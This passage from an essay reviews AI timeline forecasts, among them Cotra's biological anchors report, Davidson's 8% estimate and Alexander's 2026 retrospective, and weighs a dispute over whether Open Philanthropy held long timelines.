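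In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that Cotra got the hardest parts right. AI improved mainly through more compute, "effective compute" was a useful unit, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She made a large error on algorithms, expecting them to become about 30% more efficient each year when the measured gain was about 200%. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer.

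The 30% came mainly from the ImageNet study that Davidson also used. Cotra lowered the study's rate of about 70% a year because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one, and by then ImageNet was easy. In her model, a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP takes ten years to fall to 10³⁰ if it halves every three years, as she assumed for the anchor with the shortest feedback, but about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year.

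Alexander puts the growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, compared with an expected 3.6 times. Crox, whose work he relies on, gives about 12 times, compared with 2.5 for Davidson's later model. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of about 230 on Alexander's figures and 2,500 on Crox's.

Alexander concludes that one badly estimated number can ruin a good model, and reports that correcting the numbers moves AGI to 2030 in Davidson's later model. But in Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, correcting the growth of compute and algorithms only moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach around 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground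 in data. So nearly half of the ten-year correction comes from a judgment about what AI can do, the kind of evidence that an outside view leaves out.

A few weeks after the retrospective, Alexander used *Open Thread 422* to describe another problem with the starting amount, which a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, had noticed. Cotra had estimated that AI in 2020 was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

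If the estimate isn't tied to 2020, it is also unclear from which year the algorithmic discount should run. Moving the start date by twenty years changes the compute requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and by a factor of more than a billion if algorithms improve threefold a year. The faster algorithms improve, the more the answer depends on a date that the method can't supply, even if the model uses the right growth rate.

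*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* attacks the method more broadly. Rough estimates work when each step is roughly right. If five steps are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of about 4.7. But the errors don't cancel if a step has no connection to the question. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematode worms, and the post questions whether their nervous systems tell us anything about training an AI. Alexander anticipates this objection and argues that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, so removing them barely changes the date. The post responds that a method that produces absurd extremes gives little reason to trust the middle.

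The post also declares Eliezer Yudkowsky the winner, which is premature. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is no help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and that Cotra's dates were too late. His clearest prediction is a half-serious bet at even odds, made in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* calculated that Yudkowsky was closer if AI able to replace humanity and run the economy arrives before 2037, and that Cotra was closer if it arrives later. The commenter put the chance of arrival before 2037 at 55%, which slightly favours Yudkowsky.

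Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, while Cotra's forecast, which gave more weight to compute, put the chance of transformative AI by then at 15%. The comparison shows how much the heavier weight on compute raised the forecast at the time. Cotra later raised her figure to 35%, mostly because she lowered the bar for what counted as transformative AI.

### Forecasts in 2026

In February 2026 Alexander said serious opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. His own forecast in *My AI Opinions* is 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the last two gives about 55% by 2036. He expects the trend in METR's time horizons to continue and thinks AI may speed up its own development. Reasons for later dates include a shortage of compute, which he expects around 2028, and the possibility that AI can't learn on the job.

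Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and favors Eli Lifland's dates, which are later than Kokotajlo's. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) builds on Davidson's model, which built on Cotra's report. The group's members are less certain than their reputation suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165.

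In Crox's scenarios from 2025, the economy is fully automated between 2026 and 2035, with a mean of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more cautious, giving an average of 23% to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Critics dispute whether the survey's question allows that answer to be read as a probability.

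Alexander, at 55%, should expect Davidson's 8% to get a Brier score of about 0.47, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. There are two reasons to be cautious about adopting the 55%. First, Alexander's definition of AGI requires it to do only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with no condition on cost. The probability of AGI by Davidson's definition should therefore be lower, though it would have to fall by almost half to reach the break-even point. Second, the forecasts are far from independent. Alexander defers to Lifland, and Lifland's group and Crox both build on models by Cotra and Davidson. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that the whole discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with no ties to each other.

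### Was 8% Open Philanthropy's view?

How severely to judge the 8% forecast also depends on how its publisher used it. A funder that adopted the number as its own estimate made a different mistake, if it made one, from a funder that commissioned it as a check on other estimates.

Yudkowsky opened the dispute with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which claimed that around 2020 Open Philanthropy in effect believed AGI was thirty or more years away, had reached this belief by bad reasoning, and let it control its grants and publicity. His main evidence was Cotra's report, which he said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person represented the organisation's view. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had power over substantial funding before ChatGPT. He would not count tolerance of dissent in discussion, or a statement that AGI had a 10% chance by 2036,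 which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it will go down within the week.

A commenter with inside knowledge of the period, whose research group Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that a median of about thirty years was a fair summary if the organisation had to be assigned a single belief. But the commenter said this belief made little difference to technical grants, because people prefer to work on scenarios in which AGI comes soon. Open Philanthropy staff had also refused to tell the group their views, in case researchers adjusted their own to match. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a chance above 10% within twenty years was important to how highly Open Philanthropy ranked the cause. On that account, funding depended much more on the probability of early AGI than on the median.

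Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thinks that researchers learn what a funder wants to hear, whatever its staff intend, and that papers written to suit a relaxed funder can do more harm than good.

Davidson's 8% has a clearer record than Cotra's median. Karnofsky's 2021 summary table lists the researcher survey and the biological anchors report under "Probability estimates for transformative AI", and the 8% lower down, under "Angles on the burden of proof". Karnofsky concluded from it that AI research is young and growing fast, so nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. He used the number to argue against dismissing AGI, and his own estimate for 2036 was higher.

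Open Philanthropy's researchers were also working on a model with much shorter timelines. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* presented it two months after ChatGPT came out. The model extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up AI research, and with Davidson's settings it gave a date of around 2040 for AGI. Someone who did much of the engineering for the report says that the basic model and argument existed in Davidson's spreadsheet by December 2021, nine months after he published the 8%. Davidson spent the following year adding features and collecting criticism, and had a nearly final version well before ChatGPT's release. This counts against the suspicion that the organisation waited until short timelines were respectable.

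Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have regarded the 8% as its answer, since the same researcher was soon building a model with a median more than sixty years earlier. That model doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, which concerns the organisation's grants. The evidence on grants is mostly recollections from people who worked with the organisation or received its money. To check them, an outsider would need the grant records, including the reasons staff gave at the time.
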